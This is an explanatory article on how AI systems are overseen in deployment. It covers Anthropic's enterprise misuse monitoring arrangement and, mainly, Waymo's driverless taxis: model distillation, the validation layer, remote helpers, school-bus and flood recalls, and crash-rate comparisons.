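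Banks, hospitals and law firms had a more serious objection. Many work under rules about who may see their information, and letting another company store it requires new contracts, notices and audits. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

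Anthropic planned to introduce the arrangement in phases from autumn 2026, and in the meantime offered eligible customers Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data stored. In August, OpenAI announced a similar system that sends the company a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or answers behind it. That system is for businesses and does not change how OpenAI handles data from ChatGPT's consumer plans.

Letting the customer investigate suits cases such as a stolen password, where the customer is the victim and wants to stop the misuse. It works less well if the people who receive the warning are responsible for the misuse. It may also leave Anthropic with fewer examples of false alarms, and collecting such examples was another reason it had given for storing data.

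Neither arrangement would much help the kind of investigation Anthropic struggled with in 2025. The company promised to use the 30-day records only for safety, so an engineer looking for the cause of stray Thai characters would still depend largely on users who choose to report them.

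## Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its system combines several methods from the earlier cases. Distillation makes the driving models small enough to run in the car, automated monitoring checks for bad driving, and remote staff respond to the car's requests for guidance in unclear situations. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles, which each week together drove more than four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

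Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But they have repeatedly driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, even after a software update intended to stop this. Most of what outsiders know about the design comes from the company's blog. The evidence on the failures is firmer, because it includes recall filings, federal investigations and footage from school buses.

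### From teacher models to the car

Waymo's software starts from a large model that the company calls its foundation model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two parts of this model. A fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to locate objects around the car. A slower part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this part can prompt the car to take another route. A decoder then uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

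Waymo adapts the foundation model to three jobs: driving, simulating traffic and criticising the driving. These adapted models, the teachers, are too large for everyday use. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres in a second, so a driving model that took a second to choose a path would act on an outdated view of the road. The simulator and the critic run in data centres, but they have to cover hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo therefore distils each teacher into a smaller student. The student in the car has the same general structure as the foundation model, which Waymo says makes distillation work better.

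Waymo reports that the students keep the teachers' superior performance, but it gives no measurements. It also does not say whether the students learn to imitate the teachers' chosen paths, their probabilities or something else. In other fields, the performance of students with good average scores has sometimes dropped much more than their teachers' on unusual inputs. A driverless car also most needs the teacher's capabilities in unusual situations, so comparing teacher and student on rare events would be more informative than comparing their averages.

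*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* gives such signals as an example of what the vision-language model helps the car understand. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the teacher model had the same weakness or the student model lost some of the teacher's ability in distillation.

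### The validation layer

A separate program in the car, the validation layer, checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is supposed to block it.

The physical checks are the easier ones to picture. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a is how hard it can brake. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with braking of 6 metres per second squared, d is about 27 metres. A path that stays at 40 mph until the car is 20 metres from a stationary van would therefore fail, however confident the driving model was.

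Legal checks depend more on interpretation. To apply the rule about school buses, the software has to identify a vehicle as a school bus and detect that its signals are on. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it also says the foundation model's list of objects and their attributes makes validation possible. If the layer relies on that list, it will repeat the driving model's error when that model mislabels a bus. Waymo has not published how often the layer rejects a path or how often it lets a bad one through, so outsiders have only the company's word that it works as a backstop.

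### The simulator, the critic and release approval

Waymo describes a cycle for improving the driving model:

1. The critic scans records of real driving and flags anything unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable.
2. Waymo generates better ways of handling those moments and trains the driving model on them.
3. The new version drives in the simulator, where the critic checks that the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version if its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk.

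The simulation is closed-loop, so the simulated traffic reacts to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, a driver who cut in front of the car would do the same thing whether the car braked or swerved, so engineers could not see what would have happened next. The driving model also trains in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good driving and penalties for bad driving.

Waymo warns that without a good critic the driving model would be "grading its own homework". But the critic, the simulator and the driving model all come from the same foundation model, and models derived from another model can inherit its weaknesses. If the foundation model misrepresents how people behave around a school bus, the simulator may produce unrealistic scenes and the critic may not flag any problem in the result. Rider complaints and police reports are less likely to be affected by the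 same error. Waymo adds human judgement before a release, but its own staff decide, and it does not publish the standard they apply.

### The school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry the following month with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far Waymo's cars drive.

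In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced one cause to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, and the software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the way.

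Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous alone. The feature had caused no such trouble before, and better prediction is a sensible goal. Testing the new method alone could have shown an improvement even though the combination sent cars past children. The release had also gone through Waymo's approval process, so the simulator and the critic either failed to detect the problem or did not test for it.

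Monitoring after the release worked better, though slowly. Waymo noticed its first known case on 22 September, three days before the first related citation. In October its engineers saw that cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent fix, which reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall formally declared a safety defect, but no car had to go back to a workshop because the new software was already installed.

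The fix may have dealt with only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but by 20 November the Austin school district in Texas alone had recorded 19 incidents. One happened moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. Some incidents may not have led to a citation, but the difference suggests that the cars were also passing buses for other reasons.

Incidents continued after the update. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars are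 still breaking the law in Austin* (2026), which gives an earlier count of 22, reports that children were visible in seven of the videos.

### Remote helpers

The incident on 12 January involved a person as well as the software. When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote helper. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such helpers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its helpers only give advice and that a truck must stay safe if nobody answers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla lets its helpers drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

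Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in the company's reply letter that its helpers advise the cars but do not drive them. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer, and it usually resolves the question before anyone replies. It can also reject the advice. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but has never used it outside training.

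About 70 helpers, or one for every 43 cars, are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Sending a message one way typically takes 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from abroad. The whole exchange, including the helper's time to look and answer, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. This total matters more than the transmission delay because traffic can change a good deal while the helper is reading the screen.

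The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's guidelines, but Waymo treats the number of requests per mile and the details of incidents involving helpers as trade secrets. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers step in. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how much the cars' record depends on the helpers or how often the helpers are wrong.

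### The wrong answer in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

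The car sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. The helper answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car had acted correctly until it received the answer. It then followed a person's wrong advice, which is roughly the reverse of automation bias. This failure also differed from the one Waymo had fixed in November, when the cars' own software had determined that they were in the way.

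Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. This is a good objection, though the assurance may hold for some kinds of advice. If a helper suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But in Austin, the car's question to the helper was whether any signals were active, and it needed that fact to apply the law. Once it accepted the answer that none were, a legal check based on that answer would not have stopped it.

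The senator's report also includes questions about whether the helper had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection played a part. Neither looks like the main cause, because the helper was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would not hide lights that stayed on and stop arms that stayed out throughout. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

A mistaken "no" is much more dangerous than a mistaken "yes", because it can send the car past children, while a mistaken "yes" only makes the car wait for a bus when it doesn't need to. Waymo could require a second helper to confirm a "no". If each helper wrongly answered "no" once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. In practice, two people looking at the same poor image would probably make the same mistake more often than that, and the second check would add to the delay.

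### The inquiry into the recall

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. But 19 of the Austin district's 24 incidents came before 21 November, so the regulator must be counting incidents from later months or other places, or using a narrower definition.

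Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If the later updates solved the problem, the inquiry may find that the recall was inadequate but the cars are now safe. The lack of citations is limited evidence of this, because schools close for much of the summer and citations usually depend on camera footage. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, but a district without them would catch few violations.

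A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car passes illegally. NHTSA requested part of this data in December 2025, when it told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to state how many times each car had met such a bus. It also told Waymo to describe the helpers' role in deciding whether a car may proceed.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

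On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into a creek, according to SFist.

The sensors had detected the water, but the car responded to it wrongly. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. Unlike the school-bus fault, this one did not come from a single update. It could have gone unnoticed for years because cars seldom encounter deep water on fast roads.

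A car that stopped for every patch of water would also cause problems. SFist reports that earlier Waymo cars sometimes halted in traffic because of small puddles, and speculates that the company overcorrected. If one in 200 detected patches of water were too deep to cross, a car that stopped for all of them would make 199 needless stops for each flood it avoided. On a fast road, each needless stop risks a rear-end collision.

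Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day, using weather controls and map changes. It decided on the recall four days later, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the papers on 6 May. The restrictions keep cars away from likely floods but do not make them better at judging floodwater when they reach it, so they depend on accurate forecasts. They also reduced service, and Waymo was still not carrying passengers in San Antonio in mid-May.

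### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in parts of San Francisco. Waymo cars stalled in the road and added to the gridlock. According to SFist, the company explained that many cars had sent requests at once to confirm how to proceed at the dark junctions, which overwhelmed the staff.

Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long the cars waited, but an example with invented demand shows how such a queue forms. Suppose each of 3,000 cars normally sends one request every 30 minutes, and a helper takes 15 seconds to answer each one. The cars then send 100 requests a minute. Seventy helpers can answer 280 a minute, so there is practically no queue.

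Now suppose that the lights fail in a city with 600 of the cars, and that each of these asks for confirmation after every minute of driving. The other 2,400 cars still send 80 questions a minute, which leaves capacity for 200 from the affected city. A car that is waiting does not send new questions, so the queue settles at a level that follows from a simple formula:

average wait = (cars in the city / answers per minute) − minutes of driving between questions

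This gives a stop of 600/200 − 1 = 2 minutes, including the time the helper takes to answer. Each car then stands still for two minutes for every minute it moves, so about 400 of the 600 are stationary at any moment.

| Illustrative case | Helpers | Driving time between questions | Average wait | Cars stationary in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 70 | 30 minutes | 15 seconds | 5 |
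| Power cut | 70 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 400 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 140 | 1 minute | About 15 seconds | 120 |
| Power cut, cars ask less often | 70 | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | 35 |

In this example, teaching the cars to handle dark junctions by themselves helps more than doubling the staff does, and it avoids paying 70 extra people to sit idle on normal days. But it also removes a human check when the streets are most confusing. The real queue could be worse than calculated, because stationary cars block one another and not every helper is certified for every kind of request.

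Waymo says it plans support staffing by city, time of day and expected trips. That works when cars run into difficulty independently, since a busy hour in Phoenix may coincide with a quiet one in Miami, but not when a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Having several support centres protects against the loss of one, but does not help with a surge in questions. The rule that a car must stay safe without an answer does not help either if the safe response is to stop, because several hundred stopped cars can block a city's streets.

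### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. The company counts its crashes of a given severity, divides by the miles driven, and compares the result with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

| Miles covered | Type of crash | Reduction reported by Waymo |
|---|---|---|
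| First 127 million | Serious injury or worse | 90% |
| 220 million, to March 2026 | Any injury | 82% |

The later figure comes from Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026). It is lower because it includes minor injuries, so it does not mean the cars have become less safe. Waymo also claims 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The figures for human drivers came mainly from police reports, and the researchers adjusted them for unreported injury crashes. Peer review makes a basic methodological error less likely, but most of the authors worked for Waymo. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that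 independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The advantage is too large for chance to explain easily, but its exact size is uncertain for the worst crashes. If human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo had three, that would be a 90% reduction, but with so few crashes the true figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 98%. Deaths are rarer still. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would cause between two and three deaths in 220 million miles, and would have about a 7% chance of causing none. This comparison is also rough, because city streets have a different death rate from the nation's roads as a whole.

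The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can be safer than the average without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. The average is still a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because the taxis share the road with all of those people and replace some of them.

A more serious limitation is that many versions of the software drove these miles. The August 2025 release behaved differently from the version before it, and a good record over earlier miles could not have revealed its fault. A good record also cannot reveal faults that appear only on new kinds of road. The peer-reviewed comparison predates Waymo's public freeway rides. On 11 November 2026 California banned the company's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", after three of them had entered a construction zone and another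 had tried to get past a rolling police blockade. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the state's hazard finding with the company's crash figures.

### A low average and a repeated fault

Crash statistics leave out most of the failures described here. None of the school-bus incidents that Waymo linked to its software fault involved a collision, and neither did the one on 12 January, so they don't count towards the crash rate. A collision near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January does count. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

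Even if a school bus incident injured someone, Waymo's overall injury-crash rate would hardly change. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Over four million miles, roughly the fleet's weekly distance, human drivers would have 16 such crashes and Waymo 2.88. Suppose also that Waymo's cars meet 1,000 stopped school buses a week, illegally pass 1% of them, and injure a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. That adds 0.01 injuries a week, or about one every two years, and the reduction is still 82%. If human drivers illegally passed only 0.1% of the stopped buses they met, Waymo would be ten times worse at this task, but the overall figure would not show it.

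A software fault also recurs across Waymo's fleet until engineers find the cause and release a fix, whereas a fined driver tends to change at once. Austin's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those cited for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo had 24 citations. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because citations go to the registered owner, and Waymo owns a whole fleet while most people own a car or two.

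Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but it has not published the figures behind this claim. The Austin citation counts can't confirm or refute it, because they don't show what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. The school district had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, and 24 of them, about 0.3%, went to Waymo. Waymo's cars did about three times worse than average if they made up 0.1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus over the same period, but about three times better if they made up 1%.

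### Whether to pause during school-bus hours

On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later a NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's demand. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

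The district argued that the violations had continued after Waymo announced a fix. Children getting off a bus may step into the road without looking because they expect traffic to stop, and they have not chosen to take part in testing a car. A pause would also have prevented the incident at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January.

Waymo argued that its cars were safer than the human drivers who would replace them. On 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Suppose the pause had removed 50,000 miles of Waymo driving a week and human drivers had covered all of them. At the crash rates from the earlier example, injury crashes would have risen from 0.04 to 0.2 a week, about one extra every six weeks. The district was recording roughly one Waymo violation a week, and none had injured anyone. On these assumptions, the pause would have prevented more injuries than it caused only if at least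 one violation in six or seven would have injured someone.

This argument is reasonable but has weak points. Human drivers would not have replaced every mile, because some riders would have taken a bus or stayed at home. A typical injury crash is also much less serious than a car hitting a child crossing the road. And the calculation relies on Waymo's average safety, which is a weak excuse for the one situation in which its cars were known to be failing.

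Waymo also had a middle option that the dispute left out. It could have kept its cars off streets with school-bus stops when buses were using them, and continued to serve the rest of the city. It took a similar step after the San Antonio flood, when it changed its maps within a day. The crash record is a good reason not to shut down the whole service for eight hours a day, but a much weaker reason to refuse this smaller restriction while the fix was visibly failing.

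Waymo conceded more readily over freeway driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that, after California's ban, the company suspended freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including those in other states. California's regulator could order the cars off the road and require evidence that Waymo had corrected the faults before they returned, whereas the Austin school district could only make requests and send citations to the cars' owner.
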